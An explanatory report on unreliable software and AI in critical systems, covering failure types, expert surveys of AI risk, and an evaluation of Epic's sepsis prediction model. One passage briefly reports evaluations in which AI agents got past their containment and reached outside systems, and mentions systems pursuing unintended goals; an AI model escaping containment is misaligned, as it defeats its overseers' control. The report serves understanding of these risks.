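# Unreliable AI in Critical Systems: Why Several Fields Treat It as a Priority

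## What unreliable AI in a critical system means

Unreliable AI in critical systems is the risk that software that makes or guides decisions in hospitals, benefit offices, power grids, roads and banks will fail because its builders designed it badly, tested it too little or deployed it in conditions it could not handle. These failures can cause harm without malice or very advanced technology. For example, a formula built on bad records can cut a disabled person's care. Safety engineers, fairness scholars and researchers in AI alignment (the study of whether AI systems pursue what their designers intend) all work on the problem, often under different names.

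### Critical systems and the boundary of "AI"

A critical system is one whose failure can kill people or deprive them of their livelihoods, legal rights or an essential service. A hospital's infusion pump is a critical system, unlike an app that suggests the next song.

Engineers once used the term more narrowly. In *Safety Critical Systems* (2002), Knight gave the customary meaning as systems whose failure might endanger life, cause substantial economic loss or do extensive environmental damage, and argued for broadening it. He included telephone networks, because people will die if emergency calls stop for long, along with banking, electricity and water. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes further. Its high-risk areas include access to essential public services and benefits as well as critical infrastructure, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.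 Whatever the technology, a system is critical because of where it is used. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another.

"AI" is harder to define, because some well-documented failures involve no machine learning (software that derives its behaviour from data). In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) sorted 283 incidents from 2012 to 2021 into types of failure. They included any technology that someone had presented as AI, machine learning or "data-driven", and they acknowledge that some automated benefit systems use no machine learning.

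EU law defines AI more narrowly. Recital 12 of the AI Act, summarised in Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), excludes systems that run on rules defined solely by people. AlgorithmWatch's *European Council and Commission in agreement to narrow the scope* shows how a distinction like this applies in practice. Austria's employment agency scored job-seekers on a dozen variables to decide who could get training. The weights came from a statistical regression on past data, so a Commission spokesperson thought the score fell under the definition, though he gave no final opinion. The software that calculates French welfare payouts would fall outside it.

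AlgorithmWatch had pointed out that the Act's broader first draft would cover simple systems that have serious consequences for people. *More Than Meets the AI* (2021), from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, objected that the draft covered most software and would burden the European economy with needless costs. Official guidelines have not settled the dispute. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, complains that the guidelines exclude some systems that technically use machine learning, merely because a basic statistical rule could match their performance.

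"AI" here includes both hand-written rules and learned models, because much of the literature on failures uses the term this way, and because a computer's false accusation of fraud harms a person even if the program is simple. But a hand-written rule cannot learn the wrong thing, so its failure is poor evidence about learned models. Each case therefore needs a note saying which kind of system failed.

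### The vocabulary of failure

Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is meant to do in the conditions where people use it. A kettle is reliable if it switches off every time the water boils. Validation means gathering evidence that a system is fit for a stated purpose and setting. Checking a bathroom scale against a known weight validates it for weighing adults but not letters.

The other terms concern change. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. A driver who learned on dry summer roads faces a similar shift when the first snow falls. Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when inputs or conditions change, as when a phone still transcribes speech correctly in a noisy kitchen. Misgeneralization is behaviour learned in training that carries over wrongly to new situations. A child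 who has learned "walked" and "talked" and then says "goed" makes a similar mistake, applying a real pattern where it does not hold.

All of these depend on a definition of failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability is valid only if it comes with such a definition, a specified range of operating conditions, and documented evidence. The evidence stops being valid when the conditions change materially, for instance when someone updates the model or the documents it draws on. Knight describes a case without a usable test of failure. The software meant to shut down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency (ordinary code, no machine learning) was allowed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. It passed 48% of its test cases. The other 52% were reported as failures, but for many of them nobody could determine whether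 the software had passed.

### Four sources of failure

Some systems fail because they correctly follow a wrong rule. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because part of the ground software used the wrong units. The software involved no machine learning, and it did the arithmetic as written. Knight blamed an incorrect assumption that no one had checked, and he thought the obvious remedy, checking units more carefully next time, would miss the general problem.

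Other systems contain a model that predicts poorly from the start. In 2011 the state of Idaho began building a formula to set how much Medicaid assistance people with developmental and intellectual disabilities could receive. Recipients saw sudden cuts, and the state told their lawyers that the method was a trade secret. Raji and colleagues recount that a court then forced disclosure, which revealed that the builders had discarded two-thirds of their historical records because of entry errors and nonsensical figures, and had fitted the formula to the rest. For some tasks, better records will never exist. Raji and colleagues include predictive policing among these tasks because police data show where people report crimes and where officers look for them, which is not the same as where crimes happen.

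A third source of unreliability is a model that predicts well only on familiar data. Computer vision researchers often train models on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and then test robustness by distorting the images artificially. Models that pass these tests can still fail when lighting or pose changes in ordinary ways. This failure is the hardest to see in advance because the test scores are good.

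Finally, people may use a sound model for the wrong purpose or trust it too much. In one year, the Las Vegas police ran almost half of their facial recognition searches on photographs that the department's own records labeled unsuitable, which greatly raises the odds of a false match. Excess trust can be harder to notice. Pan and colleagues imagine a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. The repair goes wrong, although no single component appears to have failed.

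The distinction matters because fixing one source of unreliability does not fix the others. Better data might have fixed Idaho's formula, but it would not have saved the orbiter. A more accurate face-matcher would still work poorly for an officer who gives it a sketch. Real cases also mix these sources, so each party can blame the part it did not build.

### Why average accuracy says little

Developers commonly report a system's quality as one number, its accuracy, which is the share of cases it gets right. For a song recommender, that is most of what anyone needs to know. In a critical system, some errors do more harm than others. After the BBC exposed cheating in English tests that foreign students took in Britain, the testing company ETS ran voice recognition over the recordings and marked 58% of 58,459 tests "invalid". The Home Office, which lacked the expertise to check the results,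 began cancelling visas. Experts on the two sides of the dispute put the error rate anywhere from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the tests marked invalid, between about 340 and 10,000 of the findings were false. Accuracy counts a missed cheat and a false accusation as one error each, although the first leaves an undeserved certificate in circulation and the second can take away an honest student's right to stay.

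Errors also cluster. The American Civil Liberties Union used Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching product, to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots and got 28 false matches. The overall rate, about 5% of the 535 members, doesn't show that people of colour made up a disproportionate share of the 28. Errors can cluster in time as well. On 26 October 1992 London's ambulance service moved the whole city at once from manual to computer-aided dispatch, again with conventional software. The system worked at first, then all but stopped as demand rose through the day. Knight sees good reason to think that deaths or injuries followed. An average over the whole day would have understated how badly the system performed when demand was high.

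A faulty program also repeats its mistake in every file that fits the pattern, so its errors can spread far beyond the files one careless official handles. Michigan's unemployment system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases as fraud. Adding a second automated check helps less than it seems to, because both checkers may miss the same errors. Two independent checkers that each miss one error in 100 will together miss one in 10,000. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools) built on the same model tended to fail together. In the worst case, two such checkers miss exactly the same errors and still let through one in 100.

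Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, have turned part of this complaint into measurements. One of their twelve metrics, outcome consistency, comes from running each task several times and recording the share $p$ of runs that succeed. The score for that task is

$$1 - 4p(1-p)$$

which is 1 when all the runs end the same way and 0 when they split evenly between success and failure. The agent's score is the average over all tasks.

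Two agents can both have 80% accuracy but differ in consistency. If one always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, every task scores 1 and the average is 1. The other might succeed 80% of the time on every task, which gives a score of $1 - 4 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36$. An employer could give the first agent the tasks it can do and keep the others for staff, but couldn't safely hand any task to the second.

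Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times, and found that overall reliability had improved only slightly, while accuracy had risen much faster. Newer models broke fewer rules and gave better estimates of their own chance of success, but agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. The study used two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of simulated customer service, so its results provide little direct evidence about hospitals or power stations. Its reasoning about severity applies more easily to such settings. The researchers deliberately left safety out of the overall score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would otherwise look excellent.

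Benchmarks this small cannot certify a critical system. American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A system that passed all 165 tasks of the general-assistance benchmark could still, at 95% confidence, have a true failure rate of nearly 2%.

### Three research traditions and their questions

Safety engineers ask what happens when a component fails and how to contain the failure. Thomas (2017) explained in a lecture that many of their methods come from chemical plants and oil refineries, where pipes corroded and valves stuck, and where designers learned to remove any single point whose failure could bring down the whole system. The Boeing 777's flight controls follow the same logic. They have three separate channels, each with three lanes that use different processors and compilers, so that one fault is unlikely to affect them all.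 This approach is harder to apply to learned models, because no one can inspect a model for the equivalent of a corroded pipe. The maintenance technician's repair went wrong even though every part appeared to be in order. Engineers have therefore tried to bound the behaviour of the whole system. In *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a planning note from the US standards institute NIST, Sheh and Stanley (2026) want AI in infrastructure to fail safe, degrade gracefully, and be monitored for conditions outside those in which engineers have verified it.

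Fairness scholars ask who bears the errors and whether those people can contest them. In Idaho, the officials who heard appeals did not feel able to overrule the formula. According to one account, they said that questioning the result was "beyond my authority and my expertise". In the English-test affair, 12,500 people appealed their immigration decisions and 3,600 won, only a fraction of them by disproving the charge of cheating. Raji and colleagues classify a missing appeals process as a missing safety feature, in the same group as a smoke alarm that an accidental wave of the hand could switch off. This classification is useful because it makes contestability part of the engineering. They also criticize much fairness research for seeking a balance between accuracy and equal treatment while assuming that the software is accurate in the first place. They observe that audits of hiring software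 check whether protected groups pass at similar rates, but rarely whether the software predicts anything about job performance.

Alignment researchers ask what a system has learned to pursue and whether that holds in new situations. They worry particularly about goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent but pursues an aim its designers did not intend. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of published AI risks, lists it as one route to systems that act against their designers' goals, separately from "lack of capability or robustness". Reliability scores do not show which goals a system has learned, since an agent can, as Rabanser and colleagues concede, be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals at odds with what the user wants.

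Raji and colleagues dismissed this third question. In 2022 they called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature", because an industry unable to make its products work need not worry that they will work too well. The point still holds for benefit formulas, but it has turned out to be a poor forecast. Pan and colleagues cite security evaluations in which AI agents got past their nominal containment or reached real outside systems, though with the ordinary safeguards reduced or switched off. Raji and colleagues also assumed that a system must be powerful before its aims matter. A model with modest abilities that has learned the wrong cue from its training data is already a product that does not work, and an engineer, a fairness scholar and an alignment researcher would each have reason to want it removed from a hospital ward.

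## How experts rank the risk and how far fields work on it together

There is only weak evidence that engineers, fairness scholars and alignment researchers rank unreliable models among the gravest dangers of AI, although all three groups can object to the same model. When 272 AI risk experts rated 24 risks in late 2025, unreliability was not among the five they judged most severe, and the published results are not broken down by discipline. A study of 3,555 research papers suggests that specialists in AI safety and AI ethics seldom engage with each other's work, even though both fields study some of the same causes of failure.

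### How the experts rated severity

The ratings come from a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 and published the results in June 2026. The experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds.

The researchers took their 24 risks from the AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks into 24 types. The type closest to this report's subject is "lack of capability or robustness", which covers AI that fails to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions, especially in critical applications or areas that require moral reasoning.

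Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about. Of these experts, 127 claimed expertise in robustness. Only lack of transparency (163) and governance failure (155) had more self-declared experts. By comparison, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap*, a page from the research group behind the study, gives the wording of the question. It asked how likely each of five levels of harm was to occur from a given risk over the next five years, "assuming Business as Usual". That phrase meant that companies and governments would add no new safeguards specific to AI. Each expert divided 100 points among the five levels. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to privacy, civil rights and democracy. Three of them show how steeply it rises:

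| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | Brief local disruption |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | A city-wide power cut |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services, or hospitals cannot function |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities without power |
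| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | Several countries without power |

The researchers turned each set of points into one score by weighting every level by its probability. If $p_k$ is the probability of level $k$, the score is

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$$

In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert who gives 20% to negligible harm, 30% to minor, 30% to substantial, 15% to severe and 5% to catastrophic produces a score of 2.55.

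This average can give different forecasts the same score. An expert who is certain of substantial harm gives a score of 3, and so does one who thinks negligible and catastrophic harm are equally likely, though a regulator would treat those two forecasts very differently.

The score also rises by the same amount with each level of severity, although the harm grows much faster. If an expert moves ten percentage points of probability from negligible to substantial, the score rises by 0.20 and expected deaths rise by ten at most. Moving one point from negligible to catastrophic adds 0.04 to the score but at least 10,000 expected deaths. The method therefore gives more weight to likely, moderate harms than a simple count of expected deaths would, which should raise the ranking of a risk like unreliable software.

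Even so, moderate harm alone can't put a risk in the top five. Level 3 on the scale covers major rights violations that affect thousands of people, such as Michigan's false findings of fraud, while level 4 is for systematic violations that affect hundreds of thousands or millions. An expert who was sure that AI would cause several scandals of Michigan's size, and nothing worse, might put all 100 points on level 3. The risk would then score 3, which is too low.

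How large the harm looks depends heavily on whether an expert adds scattered failures together, and the question did not specify whether to do so. One panellist added up the losses from AI that performs worse for some groups than for others, and expected them to easily pass $100 million across the world economy. The same panellist raised a harder problem about a statistical formula that estimates kidney function. Some versions overestimate it for certain patients, who then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The problem is how many of those deaths to count against the formula if the alternative is an expensive blood test that the patients' insurance would not cover. Experts may have answered this differently, and so disagreed about whether the harm is large or small.

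### Outside the top five

Three risks shared the highest mean severity, 3.49. They were AI with dangerous capabilities (such as deception or weapons design), competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states), and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power scored 3.47, and false or misleading information scored 3.44. Lack of capability or robustness was not among these five, so its mean was at most 3.44.

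The experts also rated a scenario in which governments and companies take practical, cost-effective steps against AI risks. On average, they still gave all 24 risks a more than 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and gave five of them a more than 10% chance. Robustness was not one of the five, so in this scenario the experts who rated it put the average chance of catastrophe from unreliable AI between 5% and 10%.

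That is a surprisingly large number for a risk outside the top five, and it is probably too high. Saeri and colleagues say their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy did. Some panel members had also volunteered through a public form, and such volunteers may worry about AI risks more than their colleagues do.

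A general tendency to exaggerate would affect the ranking less, because it would raise every score. But only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, and different people rated different risks. The 127 who rated robustness may have given lower scores in general than the 84 who rated weapons, so some of the gap between the two scores may reflect the raters rather than the risks. Being outside the top five is therefore poor evidence that experts consider the risk small, though it does count against the claim that they consider it one of the worst.

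One panellist expected brittle behaviour and errors under unusual inputs to continue, and thought substantial harm was the most likely result in fields such as health care and finance. The same expert thought the harm could be severe if people relied too heavily on under-tested systems, and catastrophic if fragile AI ran national infrastructure or defence without a backup. Another blamed the rush to release products, in which developers "may choose to ignore edge cases", and thought financial firms were especially exposed. A third said brittleness and misgeneralization explained most performance failures in the AI systems now in use.

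### One problem under several names

The rank of "lack of capability or robustness" does not by itself show how experts rank unreliable AI, because that category covers only part of what this reference means by the term. The Repository's compilers assigned each risk to the single type that fitted best, so risks from unreliable AI are spread across several types.

The maintenance assistant gave an outdated procedure that led to a bad repair. An engineer would call this a reliability failure, but it also fits the study's definition of false or misleading information, which covers AI that inadvertently gives people incorrect information and so causes physical or material harm. That category ranked fifth. Competitive dynamics, near the top of the list, includes the danger that developers in a race will release "unsafe and error-prone systems". Even the definition of dangerous capabilities mentions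 mass harm that results from a failure in the AI system.

Other parts of the subject fall under different risk categories. A face-matching system that makes more mistakes on people of colour is an example of unequal performance across groups. A clinician trusting a poor diagnosis is an example of overreliance and unsafe use, a category whose definition mentions a medical emergency. All these categories combined might rank higher than robustness alone, but the published averages cannot be used to work out by how much. Experts who rated false information may have been thinking mostly about fake news.

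The panellists may also have disagreed about what counts as AI. One panellist, arguing that opaque models had already killed people, attributed the Boeing crashes to AI technology. If the panellist meant the two 737 MAX crashes, the example involved conventional flight-control software with no machine learning.

### Why overreliance worries people more than its score suggests

Besides rating severity, all 272 experts picked up to three risks from the full list that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, ahead of concentration of power (23.5%), large-scale disinformation (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared sense of reality (both 21.6%). Robustness again missed the top five, so at most 21.6% chose it. If all the experts used all three picks, the average risk would be chosen by 12.5% of them. The panel had no common priority, since nearly three-quarters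 did not pick even the most popular risk.

Overreliance and unsafe use came 8th on this list but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may stand out more to people who do not specialise in them, or that experts may care about things the severity scale does not measure. Both explanations are plausible, because the two rankings differ in who answered and what they were asked. Only the 111 people who claimed expertise in overreliance could rate its severity, while everyone could choose it as a concern.

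The comments suggest that "concern" meant something broader than severity. Asked about their greatest concerns, one expert chose overreliance because it would creep in unnoticed and be hard to reverse. This expert deliberately left out highly probable risks that governance or technical safeguards would probably reduce soon. Another expert answered the same question by weighing likelihood against the scale of harm, which is much closer to the severity question.

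Experts may rank unreliable AI low because they are optimistic that the problem will be solved. Someone who believes that better testing will fix brittle software may leave it out of their top three, even while expecting it to do a lot of damage in the meantime.

### Finance, health care and the other sectors

The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Vulnerability combined how much a sector depends on AI with how badly a failure would hurt it. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable overall.

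Saeri and colleagues report that finance is highly vulnerable to fraud, security weaknesses in AI, and "AI system safety failures". The last appears to refer to the Repository's group of six risks that includes robustness and misalignment, so there is no separate rating for brittle software. One panellist gave the example of a large bank whose fraud detection went down because of an outage or because the underlying model had got worse. The bank would be extremely exposed because it depends on suppliers for both.

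Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, and two of the bank's employees are among the many contributing authors. The core researchers state that the bank did not influence how they collected, analysed or reported the data. The high rating for finance is also easy to explain without such influence, because banks were using automated models on a large scale long before most other industries.

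Health care received a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance. The researchers attribute these ratings to the immediate harm that medical failures do to people. One panellist worried that doctors cannot check or contest a recommendation they do not understand, which may lead to a wrong diagnosis. Here the experts emphasised how people use a system as much as whether it works. Hotels, restaurants, farms and factories, where the researchers thought AI was less common, received medians of 2 to 3.

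These sectors do not match critical systems well. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public summary, lists what each one contains. Transport and utilities share a sector with shops and warehouses, so a power grid and a clothing chain receive the same rating. Welfare services fall under health care, but the agencies that manage social services fall under public administration, so an automated benefits system could belong to either. There is no separate vulnerability rating for railways or benefit offices.

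The panel's general answers about who should address AI risks also fit unreliable AI awkwardly. For nearly all the risks, the experts gave the most responsibility to companies that build general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. But when a state agency commissions its own formula, as Idaho's did, no such company is involved. On robustness, one panellist thought the organisation using a system should bear primary responsibility for matching it to the task. The same expert thought developers should explain clearly what their models can and cannot do, but that they fail to do so.

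### Frequent, severe and fixable

People who call a risk a priority may mean that it happens often, that it would be terrible, or that work on it would be effective. Each meaning produces a different ranking of risks.

Frequency seems the easiest to measure because researchers can count incidents. NIST's *Global perspective AI incident management risks responses and gaps* applies the Repository's categories to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, but warns that most harmful incidents go unreported. Harms from unreliable software are probably underreported more than most. Journalists report a deepfake of a politician because it is made to be seen, but a person whose benefits fall by a third may never learn that a formula was responsible. Even Idaho's recipients needed a court order to find out what was wrong with their formula.

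Another way to measure frequency is to count how many published frameworks mention a risk. That count shows how widely authors recognise the risk, but it is a poor measure of how severe they think it is, because a framework can give unreliable software and the end of civilisation the same amount of space.

The Delphi panel's severity ratings depend heavily on rare disasters, so a risk that causes harm every week can rank below one that has yet to cause any. That dependence also makes the ranking more speculative. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was, and some of the risks have no historical record that could settle the disagreement.

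A research funder needs to know how much harm each extra dollar would prevent. Suppose errors in hospital software kill 100 people a year, and a testing programme would prevent half of those deaths. A more exotic risk is expected to kill 1,000 people a year on average, and the same money would reduce it by 1%. The exotic risk is ten times as severe, but the testing programme would save 50 lives a year, compared with 10 if the money went to the exotic risk.

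The Delphi study did not cover which remedies would work or what they would cost, so it cannot support this kind of ranking. Its closest evidence is the comparison between the two scenarios. Mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points with practical safeguards, but it fell for every risk on the list, not just robustness, and each expert had to imagine what the safeguards were. The panellist who expected brittle systems to do substantial harm thought that stress tests, fail-safe design and human oversight would reduce the risk considerably. If that is right, unreliable AI should rank higher as a research priority than as a danger.

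### Why the panel cannot speak for separate disciplines

None of these rankings shows whether safety engineers agree with fairness scholars or alignment researchers. The study reports its experts' regions, genders, types of employer and areas of expertise, but doesn't break down its results by discipline. Universities employed the most experts (102), but a university job could be in computer science, law or philosophy.

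The areas of expertise people claimed do not show how they were trained, because the areas are the 24 risks themselves and people could claim as many as they liked. The totals add up to nearly 2,300 claims, or more than eight per person, so many of the 127 who chose robustness must have chosen several other risks as well.

The panel is also unlikely to represent every field with an interest in the matter, because of how its members were selected. To qualify, people needed either two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI lab or a university post focused on AI governance or risk, or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. All but three of the 272 experts had the two years of experience. An engineer who had spent a career certifying railway signals but had never worked on AI would not have qualified, even though that engineer's opinion of an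 untested model would be valuable.

The panel also reached no formal consensus on severity. For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, the researchers declared a consensus only when at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and a majority matched it exactly. They set no such threshold for severity and report averages and distributions instead. Where answers did converge, the method may have contributed, because participants in later rounds saw charts of the others' answers, along with their comments. This helps clear up misunderstandings, but it also means the final answers are no longer independent opinions.

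### Shared problems, separate papers

Published research gives more direct evidence of whether fields work together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 3,555 papers from AI safety, where most alignment research belongs, and AI ethics, which includes much of the work on fairness. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field.

The two fields do have problems in common. Both study distribution shift and flawed benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. A benchmark that rewards the wrong thing can hide a dangerous behaviour from a safety researcher and an unfair error from an ethicist, so each has a reason to fix it. Joint work would require at least that they read each other's results, but most of these papers showed no sign of that.

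The difference is clearest for robustness. About 20% of the disengaged papers, nearly 700, address it, but none of the 59 papers that bridge the two fields do. At the same rate, about 12 of the bridging papers would cover it, and the probability of finding none would be roughly two in a million, so chance is not a credible explanation. Researchers who work across both fields may be drawn to other subjects, such as governance, or robustness may seem like a purely technical matter to which an ethicist has nothing to add.

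The classification may also have produced part of the pattern. Language models sorted the papers, and a few mistakes can distort a small category. If a model wrongly labelled just 1% of the disengaged papers as bridging, that would add 34 false entries to a group of only 59. Errors in the other direction would hide real collaborations among the much more numerous disengaged papers. Mistakes on this scale would not change the 95.4% figure much, but the finding about robustness is much less secure because it rests on a few dozen papers.

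The study also provides little information about safety engineering, which is neither of its two fields, or about cooperation that isn't published in journals, such as work on standards committees. A disengaged paper may still be useful, for example if it measures how well a model handles blurred scans but doesn't cite any philosophers.

Robustness and fairness researchers who work separately can miss a failure that takes both fields' methods to detect. For example, a diagnostic model might be right 90% of the time for every group of patients at the hospital where its builders developed it. At a second hospital, it might still be right 90% of the time for most patients, but only 70% of the time for a minority who make up a tenth of the total. A robustness researcher who compares the two hospitals sees overall accuracy fall from 90% to 88% and may reasonably call the model robust. A fairness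 researcher who compares the groups at the first hospital finds no difference. Someone has to compare the groups at the second hospital to find the 20-point drop.

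## The Epic sepsis model in hospitals

Hundreds of American hospitals installed Epic Systems' program for warning of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, before outside researchers had tested it adequately. Epic also supplies the hospitals' electronic patient records. In a test published in 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that the program had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about seven in eight of its alerts were false. The program is a learned model, though a simple one, so its failure is evidence about machine learning, unlike the failures of the software behind the Mars orbiter's loss and London's ambulance dispatch.

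### A disease that is hard to catch early

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Halamka and Cerrato (2022), in *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*, report more than 1.7 million cases a year in the United States, with at least 350,000 adults dying in hospital or leaving it for hospice care. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But doctors often can't be sure that a patient has sepsis while it is developing, so a program that detected it a few hours sooner could save many lives.

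Epic was well placed to offer a sepsis prediction model. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, 56% of US hospitals and health systems use the company's software, which already holds the vital signs, test results and prescriptions that a prediction needs. Hospitals had reason to want a warning system because federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates. By 2021 the model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

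The original model is a penalized logistic regression. It multiplies each relevant value in the patient's record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the weights small unless the data clearly support larger ones. Epic fitted the weights to 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold, which Epic suggested setting between 5 and 8.

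Epic identified sepsis cases in its training data from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently. It treated each case as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, and it also gave the model antibiotics as an input. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic had in essence built a model to find the cases doctors had already noticed, at the moment they noticed them.

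Hospitals had little public evidence about how well the Epic sepsis model worked. Epic described its performance in a confidential information sheet. In Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*, Singh objected that the developer alone decides what such a sheet tests and reports.

### The 2021 test

External validation means testing a finished model on data from places or people not used to build it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, which had not contributed to the training data. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, under a definition that drew on federal clinical criteria rather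 than billing codes alone.

The researchers measured discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients by risk. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. Pick one patient with sepsis and one without, both at random. The AUC is the probability that the model gives the higher score to the patient with sepsis, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(S_1 > S_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_1 = S_0)$$

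$S_1$ is the score of the patient with sepsis and $S_0$ is the other patient's score. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random ranking gives 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63, so the model would rank about 63 out of 100 such pairs correctly.

A hospital also needs to know how many alerts its staff will get, which the AUC does not show. At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total, but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

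Singh said Epic's analysis was correct for the definition of sepsis it had used, but that a definition based on billing codes meant little to hospitals or patients. Epic had validated the model for a different purpose from the one its customers had in mind.

### What staff would see in 1,000 admissions

The study's figures correspond to a sensitivity of 33% (the share of sepsis cases that triggered an alert) and a specificity of 83% (the share of other patients who did not). About 6.6% of stays involved sepsis. For 1,000 admissions, that works out as follows:

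| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

The share of alerts that are right, known as the positive predictive value, depends on how common the disease is as well as on the model:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

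Only 22 of the 181 alerts, or 12%, would be correct, so staff would check about eight patients for each case of sepsis they found. Even if the model caught all 66 cases, at the same specificity it would still raise 159 false alarms, and only 29% of its alerts would be correct. When only one patient in 15 has sepsis, even a modest error rate among patients without it produces more false alarms than correct alerts.

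Overall accuracy would be an especially bad measure here, because the model was right about 797 of these 1,000 patients, or roughly 80%, while a program that never raised an alert would be right about 934.

A correct alert may not help if a doctor is already treating the patient. The model correctly flagged only 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or about five per 1,000 admissions and one for every 38 alerts.

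For the same reason, the missed cases imply less harm than their number suggests, since doctors would have recognised sepsis in many of the 44 patients without an alert. The danger is greatest if staff come to take the lack of an alert as reassurance. The 2021 study did not measure whether they did, or whether anyone died as a result.

False alarms also cause harm, including unnecessary antibiotics and alert fatigue, in which staff see so many false warnings that they start to ignore all warnings. The figure of eight patients per case assumes that staff respond only to the first alert for each patient. If they rechecked the patient every time the score passed 6, they would need 109 checks to find each case of sepsis developing within the next four hours, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021). *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the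 patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, though it attributes this to their workload as much as to the model.

### Reading the doctors' suspicions

A sepsis model can have an excellent record without helping doctors detect sepsis if it relies on signs that they already suspect it. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood tests and antibiotics, and those orders go into the record that the model uses. Its score then rises because a doctor has already noticed the problem. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer. X-ray models that learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease exploit a similar shortcut.

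Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much this mattered. They examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and looked for the first sign that clinicians were acting on a suspicion of sepsis. The signs were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood) or a lactate measurement (a test for a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen). In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

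The researchers then scored the model three times, each time discarding more of its later predictions:

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

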